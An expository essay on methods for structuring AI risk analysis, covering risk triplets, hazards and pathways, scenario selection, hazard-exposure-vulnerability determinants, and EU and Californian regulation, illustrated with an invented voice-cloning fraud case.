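# Structuring the analysis of AI risks: drivers, pathways to harm, expert estimates and monitoring

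## What it means to break a risk into parts

In structured risk analysis, analysts divide a danger into parts, judge each part on the evidence that bears on it, and combine those judgments to estimate how likely harm is and how large it could be. Engineers developed the approach for nuclear power stations, where they couldn't count the accidents they most feared because none had yet happened. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar shortage of records. No one has a table of past cases from which to calculate the chance that a terrorist group makes a weapon with an AI model's help, and a single overall guess at that chance is hard to check or even to argue with. A guess about one part of a risk is easier to correct. For example, experiments and banks' fraud records can help analysts estimate how many people believe a faked voice on the telephone.

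### Three questions

The definition of risk behind most of this work is more than forty years old. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that to analyse a risk is to answer three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and how bad would the consequences be if it did happen? The answers make a list. Each line of the list holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure of the damage *x*, and the risk *R* is the whole list:

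R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

According to the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), the definition has been used in many applications, particularly in the nuclear industry and by its American regulator.

An invented case shows why Kaplan and Garrick wanted a list instead of a single number. A fraudster uses an AI tool to copy a young man's voice and phones his grandmother. Suppose that over a year she has a 1 in 100 chance of losing $500 to a caller who begs for gift cards, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $50,000 to one who talks her into transferring her savings. Probability times damage is $5 in both scenarios, yet she can absorb the smaller loss and the larger one would ruin her. Kaplan and Garrick called the popular formula "probability times consequence" misleading for this reason. They preferred a curve that gives, for each size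 of loss, the chance of losing at least that much. If only one of the two frauds can happen in a year, the grandmother's curve has two steps: a 101 in 10,000 chance of losing $500 or more, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $50,000.

Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for what repeated trials show and "probability" for a degree of confidence. To give the numbers a fixed meaning, they imagined a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone who is exactly as confident of an event as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower gives it a probability of 0.632. Police files might supply a frequency for telephone fraud. An attack that nobody has yet carried out has no frequency, so the analyst has to state a degree of confidence and defend it.

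Two people can therefore give different figures for the same risk without either making a mistake. Kaplan and Garrick's example was a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that someone had hidden a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said it was safe to reach inside, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed.

Critics of nuclear risk analysis had already raised an objection that applies to any such list: the real list of scenarios is infinite, and the dangerous ones may be those that nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed, and proposed adding a last line, "other", and asking what probability to assign it. They noted that one piece of evidence is always available, since nothing on that line has happened so far, or it would have its own place on the list. The strength of this evidence depends on the length of the record, so it is worth something for a type of reactor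 with decades of operation but very little for an AI model released last month.

### Hazard, pathway and harm

In everyday speech, "risk" covers several things that an analyst has to keep separate. A hazard is something that could cause harm, a pathway is the sequence of steps by which it does so, and the harm is the resulting loss. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is the hazard, and crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat but a small one on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. They counted both the ship and awareness as safeguards, since a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is in less danger from it.

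In driving, for example, the hazard is a heavy car moving at speed. On one pathway, the driver glances at a phone, the car drifts over the centre line towards an oncoming car, and neither driver brakes in time. The harm may be an injury or a death, and each has its own likelihood. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), an assessment of accidents at American nuclear plants, used the same example and put an individual's yearly chance of injury on the road at about 1 in 130 and of death at about 1 in 4,000.

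In the fraud case, the hazard is a tool that can imitate a voice from a short recording. The pathway starts with a video of the grandson on a public website. A fraudster uses the tool to copy his voice and phones the woman, who is frightened into ordering a transfer, and a bank carries it out. The harm is the loss of her savings. Standards bodies and European regulators often call the hazard a "risk source".

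### Why a capability is not the size of a risk

Most of what AI developers publish about the risks of their models concerns capabilities, such as how well a model finds flaws in software or answers a virologist's questions. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object that capability scores are only inputs to a risk estimate, which has to be expressed in terms of likelihood and harm. A capability is a source of risk, but whether it leads to damage also depends on who might misuse it, which targets they would choose, what steps they would have to complete and what defences they would face. Touzet and colleagues add that even the capability score is an imperfect measure, because success on one benchmark (a standard test for AI models) probably draws on several abilities at once.

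Suppose last year's voice tool needed a minute of recorded speech and this year's needs three seconds. Whether the grandmother's risk has risen depends on factors that can't be measured by testing the tool. If fraudsters could already find a minute of almost anyone's speech online, the improvement gains them little. If her bank holds every first transfer to a new account for a day and calls the customer back, a more lifelike voice may gain them almost nothing. Her risk can also rise while the tool stays the same, for instance because someone starts selling it cheaply with a list of phone numbers.

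Capability tests are still useful because a developer can run them before release, whereas the conduct of criminals and the alertness of banks are hard to observe and change from month to month. The tests are more informative when a model does poorly than when it does well. If a model cannot do something that a pathway requires, that pathway is closed whatever the criminals intend, but if it can, the analyst learns only that one step is open. But a poor result is reliable only if the testers drew out everything the model can do. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the European Union's rules for advanced models, therefore requires a safety margin in case they did not.

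### By sequence and by conditions

Analysts break a risk into parts in two main ways. They can follow the order of events from the hazard to the harm, or they can ask which conditions make the harm more or less likely, however it comes about. The two approaches developed in different fields.

The sequence approach became established through the *Reactor Safety Study*. In the early 1970s, about 50 commercial nuclear plants were running in the United States. Reactors of the type studied had operated for some 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, but that record was too short to show how rare meltdowns were. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led a group that spent three years on the problem. They started from an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, and asked at each point whether the next safety system would work, using diagrams called event trees and fault trees.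 They then estimated the probability of a meltdown from existing data on pumps, valves and operator mistakes.

They estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. The harm from a melt depended mainly on the amount of radioactivity released, the weather and the number of people exposed, and they calculated the health effects for 140,000 combinations of these. They put the chance of an accident that killed ten or more people within about a year at 1 in 3,000,000 per plant per year. Together, these estimates imply that only about one core melt in 150 would kill that many people so soon. Someone who used the chance of a melt as the chance of such a disaster would have overestimated it by a factor of about 150. Treating a model's capability as the size of its risk is the same kind of error.

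Thomas Wellock, historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, writes in the agency's history page *The Reactor Safety Study* that officials had hoped to convince the public that reactors were safe, and that the study's executive summary stated the low probabilities with more confidence than the data supported. A review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and the Commission disavowed the summary. Two months later, in 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had a severe accident, to which a small loss of coolant and operator errors both contributed. Rasmussen's group had named both as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. The study's account of how a reactor might fail thus held up better than its confidence in its total risk figures, and within a few years American regulators were using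 the technique to decide on designs, licences and inspections.

Researchers on natural disasters began from a different puzzle: storms of similar strength kill thousands of people on one coast and very few on another. The difference lies largely in who lives in the storm's way, how they are housed and whether they can get out. Disaster research therefore came to treat risk as the meeting of a hazard with exposure (the people and things it can reach) and vulnerability (what makes them likely to suffer badly), a scheme that climate scientists later adopted and extended. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, brought it to AI as

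Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

where the multiplication sign means only that the three interact. Their illustration is a chemical plant. Its owners can use less dangerous chemicals, which reduces the hazard; they can build far from towns, which reduces exposure; or they can give the workers protective clothing, which reduces vulnerability. Conditions like these, which push a risk up or down, are its drivers.

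Each approach misses something. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that analysts who search backwards for a "root cause" see only linear chains of cause and effect, and so overlook feedback loops, commercial pressure to cut corners, or a company culture in which nobody reports a fault. Some harms also have no triggering event to trace back to, as would be the case if pay in an occupation sank over ten years while firms handed its tasks to software. A list of conditions, on the other hand, gives no probabilities, and analysts cannot put numbers into Hendrycks and Mazeika's equation as it stands.

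A driver usually acts on a particular step. A public campaign about cloned voices lowers the chance that the grandmother believes the caller, and a day's delay on transfers lowers the chance that the money leaves her account. Once analysts have matched drivers to steps, they can work out how much a change in one driver would alter the final estimate.

### Who now requires it

Until recently, mostly researchers and a few AI companies analysed AI risks in this way. Legislators have now given the practice some legal weight, most explicitly in the European Union. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". This roughly means a risk that comes with the most powerful capabilities, can spread widely and would have a significant effect on the EU market. Providers can meet these obligations by following a voluntary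 Code of Practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to writing scenarios for each systemic risk, modelling the pathways by which it could come about, and estimating the probability and severity of the harm. These commitments correspond to Kaplan and Garrick's three questions.

The commitment allows an estimate to be a probability distribution, a range of percentages set against a range of losses in euros, or a single word such as "moderate". Signatories promise to use methods that are at least "state of the art", which the chapter's glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice, without naming a method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, finds no consensus on what the state of the art is. A named method might soon have become outdated, but without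 one a provider and a regulator can disagree in good faith about whether an analysis is good enough.

The Code also gives capability priority over estimates of risk. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, signatories generally set tiers. They must define these tiers by what the model can do, and may add estimates of risk. They must also take their analysis into account in the final decision, but they can satisfy the rule on tiers without stating how much harm a tier represents.

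The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance. The underlying obligations have applied since 2 August 2025. Enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), and a year later for models that were already on the market, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a notice from Portugal's trade agency, AICEP.

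California took a different approach with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. The statute defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, which must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. It also limits the kinds of incident that count, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. It addresses likelihood only with the words "foreseeable and material". The definition therefore excludes harm that builds up over many small incidents. Fraud with cloned voices could cost Californians more than $1 billion in a year and still not qualify, because no single call causes losses near that amount.

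SB 53 requires certain developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety frameworks and report safety incidents, but it largely lets them decide how to assess the risk. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which the Carnegie Endowment first published, describes an arrangement in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check their claims. The system for checking those claims is still being developed. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. On 18 November 2026 the state published proposals for further legislation, which include safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers, according to Varona (2026), in *Newsom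 Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

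## Setting the question and choosing which scenarios to analyse

Before estimating a risk, analysts have to settle which decision they want to inform, how they will measure the harm and over what period, which AI system and setting they mean, and whether to estimate the whole risk or only the part that AI adds. Two competent teams that make these choices differently will produce estimates that cannot be compared.

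Phone fraud can also target firms. In an invented country, callers imitate the voice of a chief executive or finance director and persuade an employee to send money to an account the callers control. The banking regulator is considering a call-back rule, which would require bank staff to ring a firm on a number already on file before sending a large payment to an account the firm has never paid. The regulator wants to know whether the rule is worth its cost.

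### Fixing the question

A company about to release a voice-cloning tool would instead ask how much its release would add to the losses from the same calls, and one analysis may not answer both questions. Jackson and colleagues report that experts at their workshop expected the field to need several models of a risk, because decisions differ in what they require. Judging whether a risk has crossed a limit requires a model that is clear near that limit, while choosing between safeguards requires one that gets the steps that lead to harm right.

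The analyst next chooses a unit of harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) develops a six-step method, mainly on cyber attacks, where it measures harm in US dollars. Dollars also suit the fraud case, although they leave out the clerk who loses her job and the firms that stop trusting phone calls. Where harms have no common unit, analysts can use a severity scale. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses six levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, with separate definitions for deaths, economic damage, environmental damage and other kinds of loss. Such a scale lets an analyst compare a blackout with an epidemic, but its bands are too wide to show a regulator whether a rule would save $2 million or $6 million.

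A probability needs a stated time period. An event with a constant 1 per cent chance of happening each year has almost a 10 per cent chance of happening within ten years. Murray and colleagues estimate risk over the next twelve months, but even that may be too long for AI. Jackson and colleagues point out that most current risk models show one likely attack against one fixed set of defences, while attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month. Analysts can build those changes into the model, which gives them many more quantities to estimate, or they can keep the model simple and redo it often.

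Assessors also have to say which AI system they mean. Jackson and colleagues assess the whole system, including its tools and interface, because the same model can pose a different hazard in a different setting. A voice model offered through a paid service that checks its customers' identity is less useful to a fraudster than the same model offered as a free download. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors write down the system's architecture, intended uses, setting and safeguards at the outset. They also warn that a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use) may describe a narrower setting than the one in which the system will run, and so leave out some of its risks. Many early frameworks left the boundary vague. *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) examined 16 frameworks that governments, companies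 and other organisations had published by November 2022, and found that seven did not specify which stages of a system's life they covered.

The last choice is whether to estimate total risk or uplift, which is the risk that AI adds to what would exist without it. The regulator needs the total, because the call-back rule stops a gifted mimic as well as a fraudster with software, while the company with the new tool needs the uplift. To find the uplift, Murray and colleagues first use historical rates and incident reports to estimate every part of a scenario for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then estimate the same parts for attackers who have it. Scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no baseline, because they cannot happen without AI.

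In other cases, the baseline exists but is becoming harder to observe. Jackson and colleagues expect criminals to work AI into their operations in ways that outsiders cannot see, so recent records will no longer show what criminals would have achieved without it. Researchers may then have to compare volunteers who have AI help with volunteers who do not. In the fraud case, some of last year's losses already involved cloned voices, and victims can seldom tell a clone from a human impersonator.

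The regulator's analysts decide to ask how much money firms in the country should expect to lose over the next twelve months, after recoveries, to callers who imitate an executive's voice, and how much they would lose if the callers had no AI. The expected loss is the average over all the ways the year might go, weighted by their probability. The analysts include every voice tool that a criminal could buy or download during the year, since they cannot know which one a caller will use.

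### Two ways to list hazards

Once the question is set, analysts need a list of what could go wrong, and they can start with risks other people have identified. The MIT AI Risk Repository lists a large number of risks, some observed and others only foreseen. Jackson and colleagues note that many of its entries overlap, so analysts can't add them up as separate risks. A catalogue is quick to consult and helps analysts remember well-known risks, but it omits hazards that nobody has written down. Analysts also still have to specify an actor, a target and a method for an entry such as "fraud".

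Wisakanto and colleagues start from the AI system. Since no list of hazards can be complete, they propose to sample the possibilities in an orderly way, going through the system's characteristics, or "aspects", one at a time. The aspects fall into four categories:

- **Capabilities** are what the system can do, such as copying a voice or planning a task.
- **Domain knowledge** is what it has learned about a field, such as how firms approve payments.
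- **Affordances** are the inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act, such as a connection to the telephone network.
- **Impact domains** are where the harm would fall: on individuals, society or the natural world.

The four levels below the categories are groups of aspects, single aspects, clusters of hazards and individual hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues aim for broad coverage at the top three levels. The entries at the bottom two are only examples, and assessors have to add hazards that fit the system they are assessing. Existing catalogues can help. For example, Wisakanto and colleagues take "phishing" from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and use it to add an entry under knowledge of psychology for AI-written messages aimed at a particular victim.

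Assessors then examine each aspect in three ways. In bottleneck analysis, they suppose that one aspect reaches the highest level plausible for the system while everything else stays the same, and ask what becomes possible. If a voice tool could also dial numbers and hold a conversation by itself, fraudsters could call thousands of firms too small to be worth a person's time. Assessors can also suppose a change in the victims' behaviour. If firms began to let a single employee approve any payment by phone, today's tools would become more dangerous.

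The next technique separates harm that a system causes by doing something well from harm that it causes by doing something badly. A voice-cloning tool can cause harm through competence if it copies a voice perfectly, and through incompetence if its consent check fails to notice whose voice it is copying. The same tool can do both. Wisakanto and colleagues think that ordinary performance tests are better at finding incompetence, and that competence will cause the larger harms. Finally, assessors consider aspects in pairs and look for harms that neither could cause alone. For example, a caller with a convincing cloned voice may not get past the switchboard without knowing how the firm pays its bills.

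The method sacrifices some depth for this breadth. Wisakanto and colleagues say they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They offer shallower and deeper versions of the procedure, and let each assessor judge when the search under an aspect has gone far enough. Reviewers from established risk fields liked the approach, but Wisakanto and colleagues leave it to future studies to test whether it finds more hazards than a good brainstorming session and whether two teams would find the same ones.

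### From 560 combinations to a handful

A hazard becomes a scenario once the analyst says who uses it, against whom and how. Murray and colleagues call these the actor, the target and the vector, and take each from an existing list so that others can repeat their work. For cyber attacks, they take the actors from a five-level scale by the research organisation RAND, which runs from hobbyists to top-priority operations by the most capable states. They take the targets from American and British government lists of critical sectors, such as finance, healthcare and defence, and the vectors from an analysis of real attempts to use AI in attacks.

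Together the lists give 560 combinations, or 112 for each level of attacker. Modelling them all would take too long, since a single model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. Murray and colleagues therefore cut the number in two stages. In the first, they favour scenarios that records show to be common and typical of the actor, keep a few unusual ones for variety, and drop implausible combinations, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence target.

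From what remains, they choose scenarios that show how AI would help the attacker, looking for three effects. AI may give attackers a capability they lacked, making an attack more effective. It may increase their throughput, so that they can attack more often or more widely. Or it may make something new possible, for instance by letting attackers probe an electrical grid so often and so broadly that previously sufficient defences fail. Cyber experts check the selection as it develops.

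The same rules apply to the fraud case. Suppose the regulator's analysts list three kinds of actor (a lone fraudster, an organised group and a dishonest employee), three sizes of firm and three methods (a recorded voice message, a live call to an employee and a live call to the firm's bank). That makes 27 combinations. The table shows four they keep, one of them with an added twist, and one they drop.

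| Actor | Target | Method | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised group | Medium-sized firm | Live call to a payments clerk | Keep: mimics did this before AI (history) |
| Organised group | Large firm | Live call to the firm's bank | Keep: the banker knows the director's voice, so the imitation has to be good (capability) |
| Lone fraudster | Small firms | Recorded voice messages | Keep: one person can now send thousands (throughput) |
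| Organised group | Small firms | Live calls to employees, with software doing all the talking | Keep: no fraudster could do this before (novelty) |
| Lone fraudster | Large firm | Live call to the firm's bank | Drop: one person is unlikely to know enough about the firm's accounts (plausibility) |

The rules conflict, because a really new scenario has no history. Murray and colleagues admit that their selection favours familiar scenarios. Experts had suggested to them that AI agents might attack self-driving vehicles with AI-driven worms, a scenario with a new actor, target and vector. They think favouring familiar scenarios may be justified over twelve months, since new ones probably make up a fairly small share of what could happen. They give no data for this, and the argument is weaker if AI improves faster or the horizon is longer. New scenarios could also account for a large share of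 the harm, despite being few, if they are the most severe.

### What a partial list can support

However well they choose, the analysts end up with some scenarios and not others. The total is the sum of the two parts:

total expected loss = loss from modelled scenarios + loss from omitted scenarios

An omitted scenario can add to firms' losses but can't reduce them, so the modelled sum is a lower bound on the total, but only if the analysts haven't overestimated the scenarios they modelled or counted the same theft under two of them. The modelled uplift may be higher or lower than the true figure, because uplift can be negative in an omitted scenario, such as one in which banks use AI to spot imitations.

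Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods produce lower bounds, which are better suited to finding the main pathways and comparing safeguards than to providing assurance that a system is safe. As an invented example, suppose the four scenarios in the table have a total expected loss of $10 million. The call-back rule would prevent $6 million of that, and a staff training scheme that costs the same would prevent $2 million. Omitted scenarios would reverse this order only if training prevented over $4 million more than the rule in those scenarios, or if the rule drove fraudsters towards methods it doesn't cover. The regulator can check both possibilities and then choose between the safeguards even though the list of scenarios is incomplete.

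Suppose the regulator has promised to keep losses below $15 million. The estimate of $10 million does not show that it has succeeded, because the omitted scenarios may cost firms another $5 million or more. If the modelled scenarios came to $20 million, the regulator would know it had failed without estimating the rest. A partial list of scenarios can therefore show that a risk is too high but not that it is acceptable.

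To get round this, Murray and colleagues propose judging how the modelled scenarios relate to the wider category they represent, and lowering the limit to match. If the regulator's analysts believed that their four scenarios accounted for 40 per cent of all losses, the limit for those four would be $6 million, and an estimate of $10 million would breach it. At 70 per cent the limit would be $10.5 million, and the same estimate would pass. Whether the estimate passes therefore depends on a percentage that is hard to defend, because it depends on the size of the losses the analysts have not modelled.

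Omissions also occur within scenarios. Where an attacker could complete a step in several ways, modellers normally add a small probability for ways they haven't thought of, similar to the "other" entry that Kaplan and Garrick wanted at the end of every list. Murray and colleagues set this probability to zero for simplicity, and acknowledge that they have not included every possible route. They also do not estimate total risk. They found that experts could give credible estimates only for very detailed scenarios, and they gave up some breadth to get that detail.

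### How an omission shows

Analysts can find some gaps before any harm occurs by working backwards. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors trace scenarios both forwards from the AI system to the harm and backwards from the harm to whatever made it possible. The regulator's analysts would start from the moment the money leaves and ask who can send it. A clerk and the bank can, but so can the outside bookkeeper who pays the bills for many small firms, and the table has no row for a call to a bookkeeper.

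Another check is to count the scenarios by severity and likelihood, which the workbook accompanying Wisakanto and colleagues' method does automatically. If the analysts have dozens of frequent, small losses and no rare, ruinous ones, either ruinous losses are impossible or nobody has looked for them. Assessors also have to record why they stopped searching under each aspect, so a reviewer can start with those reasons.

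Analysts can later test their scenarios more rigorously against real cases. Suppose banks record $16 million of these losses by the end of the year, against the estimate of $10 million. The analysts may have underestimated their four scenarios or missed others, and they can find out which by sorting the cases by scenario. If the thefts that match the table total about $10 million, the other $6 million came from scenarios they missed. This works only for reported thefts, and some firms may be too embarrassed to tell their banks.

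## Breaking a risk into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response

A scenario describes who attacks whom and how, but not why one firm pays a caller with a cloned voice while another hangs up. To explain the difference, analysts sort the conditions behind the scenario under hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response. *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment* (Simpson, Mach and colleagues, 2021) calls these four headings determinants and the individual conditions under them drivers. When people die in a flood, for example, heavy rain is a driver of the hazard and access to shelter is a driver of vulnerability.

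### The four determinants

Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, looked for AI systems in which hazard, exposure or vulnerability was the main concern. One of their examples for hazard is software that looks for skin cancer. It may be more accurate than a doctor, but a missed cancer can kill the patient.

Exposure matters more with recommender systems, which pick the videos and advertisements that people see online. They seldom do serious harm to any one user, but they influence everyone on the largest platforms, so a very large number of people lose a little privacy or self-control. Exposure can also extend beyond a system's users, since the greenhouse gases from training and running AI models affect people who have never used one.

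Social robots, which help care for older people or teach children with autism, illustrate vulnerability. They usually work in small, controlled settings and typically fail by misreading an emotion or breaking a social rule, so the concern comes mostly from how vulnerable their users are.

Each determinant has its own kind of remedy, as with Hendrycks and Mazeika's chemical plant, but some remedies may be unavailable. Officials can't stop a volcano from erupting, for example, but they can limit exposure by refusing permission to build beside it. For general-purpose AI models, whose uses nobody can list in advance, Zanotti and colleagues suggest limiting exposure by releasing them to a few users first. They admit that a small trial will miss any risk that appears only when millions of people use a model.

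Response, the fourth determinant, means the measures people take against a risk. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, had long treated the capacity to respond as part of vulnerability. Simpson and colleagues separate the two to highlight the specific actions open to a decision maker. Poverty and a late evacuation order can both raise the number of deaths in a flood, but on the day of the flood a mayor can change only the order. Simpson and colleagues also count a decision to do nothing as a response.

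### What the multiplication sign means

Under Hendrycks and Mazeika's formula, risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability, there is no risk if any of the three is absent, as Zanotti and colleagues also point out. For example, a firm that never pays on a spoken instruction is not at risk from calls that ask for payment, however good the imitation. The formula also suggests that a change in one determinant matters more when the others are large. Teaching clerks to doubt a caller will save more money in a country where thousands of firms accept instructions by phone than in one where ten do.

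The multiplication sign does not justify scoring each determinant from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores. Vulnerability has no natural unit, and a firm that scores 4 is not twice as vulnerable as one that scores 2. Multiplying would also treat a scenario that scores 4 for hazard and 2 for exposure as equal to one that scores 2 and 4, which is right only if a step on one scale matters as much as a step on the other. Analysts rarely have evidence for this.

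Multiplying the determinants can also mislead when one changes in response to another. Suppose half of all firms train their clerks so well that fraudulent callers never fool them. Fraudsters will probably turn to the other half, so losses will fall by less than the 50% expected if they chose firms at random.

*AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024) expresses the thinking behind the European Union's AI Act as risk = hazard ÷ safeguards. In this formula, more safeguards always mean less risk, so it cannot represent a safeguard that does harm.

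### One driver each, then several

Simpson and colleagues sort risk assessments into three categories of increasing complexity. In category 1, the analyst picks a single driver for each determinant. In category 2, each determinant can have several drivers, which may strengthen or weaken one another. Category 3 also includes how separate risks affect each other.

They illustrate the difference with the European heatwave of May to August 2018, when railway lines buckled. In a category 1 assessment of the risk to transport, the hazard is extreme heat, vulnerability is the heat tolerance of the rails, and exposure is how long the track stayed hot. The response is the restriction of shipping on rivers that had run low, which made it harder to use boats instead of trains. Carbon Brief's *How to assess the multiple interacting risks of climate change* (2021), a plain-language account of the framework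 by its developers, instead defines exposure as the location of the track. Both choices are sensible, so an analyst has to state which one they are using.

Category 1 works less well for the wildfires of the same summer, which killed more than 100 people in the Attica region of Greece. Besides heat, strong winds and drought contributed to the hazard, and an early spring had produced extra vegetation, which drew moisture from the soil faster than usual. Land use was also badly planned, and the authorities did not coordinate evacuation and firefighting well enough. An analysis with one driver per determinant would have left out most of these factors.

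An analysis that considers only one driver may also choose the wrong one. Researchers attributed the summer's crop losses more to drought than to heat, so an assessment of farming that considered only temperature would have missed the main cause. Some drivers offset others. Harvests in parts of central and northern Europe fell by up to half, but the south had more rain than usual and good growing conditions, which prevented sharper rises in food prices.

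Simpson and colleagues traced the connections in the heatwave after the event, so the example doesn't show that a category 2 assessment in early 2018 would have picked out the drivers that mattered. The work also grows quickly with the number of drivers, because four drivers form 6 pairs that might interact and twelve form 66. Simpson and colleagues accept that analysts will often begin with a simple assessment, provided they update it as they learn about interactions. A reasonable rule is to add a driver only if it could change the decision.

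### When a response creates risk

The main addition in Simpson and colleagues' framework is that responses to climate change can cause harm, as well as climate change itself. Growing crops for fuel helps to cut emissions, but more people may go hungry if those crops displace food crops. A response may harm a different industry or region from the one it was meant to help. Some decision makers don't foresee the harm, while others accept it because the response solves the problem they care about most.

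Including these side effects also helps explain why officials fail to act. A politician on an eroding coast has to consider the danger to houses and the chance of losing office if enough voters oppose the plan to deal with the erosion. An analyst who counts only the danger from the sea will find the politician's delay irrational.

Novelli and colleagues apply the same idea to AI regulation under the name "ancillary risks". If a government bans an AI system, people lose its benefits, and whatever replaces it may have its own dangers. The ban may still be right, but regulators have to compare the outcomes with and without it.

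In the fraud case, a call-back rule would lead clerks to expect calls from their bank, so a fraudster could pose as the bank and ask a clerk to "confirm" a payment that nobody had ordered. The regulator can reduce this danger, for instance by forbidding banks to ask for passwords on such calls, but only if its analysts foresee it.

### From determinants to a legal grade

The AI Act sets obligations by level of risk and assigns many systems to a level by their area of use. The draft that Novelli and colleagues worked from had four levels: unacceptable (banned), high, limited and minimal. They objected that the same system can be dangerous in one setting and fairly harmless in another, and proposed grading scenarios instead, by hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response.

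The inputs to their procedure are the likelihood of harm, which depends on the drivers of hazard and response, and its severity, which depends on hazard, exposure and vulnerability. They apply it to software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. The hazards include poor training data and workings that nobody can inspect. Defendants are exposed, as are principles such as equality and the right to a defence. Poverty and ethnicity can make defendants more vulnerable, and so can judges and lawyers who don't understand the software's limits. One response is a rule against using indicators such as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic background.

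The analyst then looks up the grade in a matrix:

| Severity | 0–20% likely | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Limited | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Serious | Minimal | High | High | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Moderate | Minimal | Limited | High | High | High |
| Light | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | High | High |
| Negligible | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Limited | Limited |

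Much of the result depends on judgment. Novelli and colleagues give no rule for turning a list of drivers into a percentage, and they attach no time period to the percentages. They acknowledge that someone else might grade a moderate harm with a likelihood of 20 to 40 per cent as high instead of limited. The first column is a bigger problem because it grades both a 1 in 6 chance and a 1 in 6 million chance of serious harm as minimal, the level at which the draft Act relied on voluntary codes of conduct.

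The way the procedure divides the determinants between likelihood and severity is also doubtful. A clerk's fear of questioning her director makes a theft more likely, but the procedure counts vulnerability only towards severity.

In a second stage, Novelli and colleagues check whether the legal restrictions attached to a grade are proportionate, using a formula from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

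W = (I × A₁) ÷ (C × A₂)

*I* is how far the restrictions interfere with the value that the system serves, such as public safety, and *A₁* is the general weight of that value. *C* is the importance, in this case, of protecting the value that the system threatens, and *A₂* is that value's general weight. Each takes a score of 1, 2, 4 or 16. Novelli and colleagues treat a result between 1 and 4 as proportionate. In their example of the crime-prediction software, *I* is 16 and the other three scores are 4, so the result is 4 and the restrictions are barely proportionate. If *A₂* were 2, the result would be 8 and the restrictions would be disproportionate. Changing one score by one step can therefore reverse the conclusion, and they concede that nobody can fix the weights of fundamental rights in advance.

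AI4People's *The AI Act Mitigation Initiative*, which their paper inspired, gives organisations that use AI systems a way to reassess those systems' risk levels and possibly reduce their own obligations. Because these organisations benefit from a low rating, an outside reviewer would need to see why they rated each driver as they did.

*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) keeps the derivation of likelihood and severity but leaves the final balancing to qualitative judgment. It connects this method to Article 27 of the Act, which requires public bodies and some other organisations to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. The organisation has to describe how it will use the system, which groups the system could harm, who will oversee it and what will happen if harm occurs. These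 items correspond fairly well to the determinants, but the paper does not use them consistently. Its example lists legal principles such as equality under exposure, and then the paper describes the exposed asset as the AI system and its applications. An analyst who followed the later wording would assess harm to the software instead of harm to the defendant, whom the assessment is meant to protect.

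### Other ways to divide a risk

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI, splits a risk into deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability (E-T-C). Researchers at the laboratory used this split in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) to identify critical risks in seven areas, including cyber attacks, manipulation and AI research that runs out of human control. Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the assessment in February 2026 under the same title.

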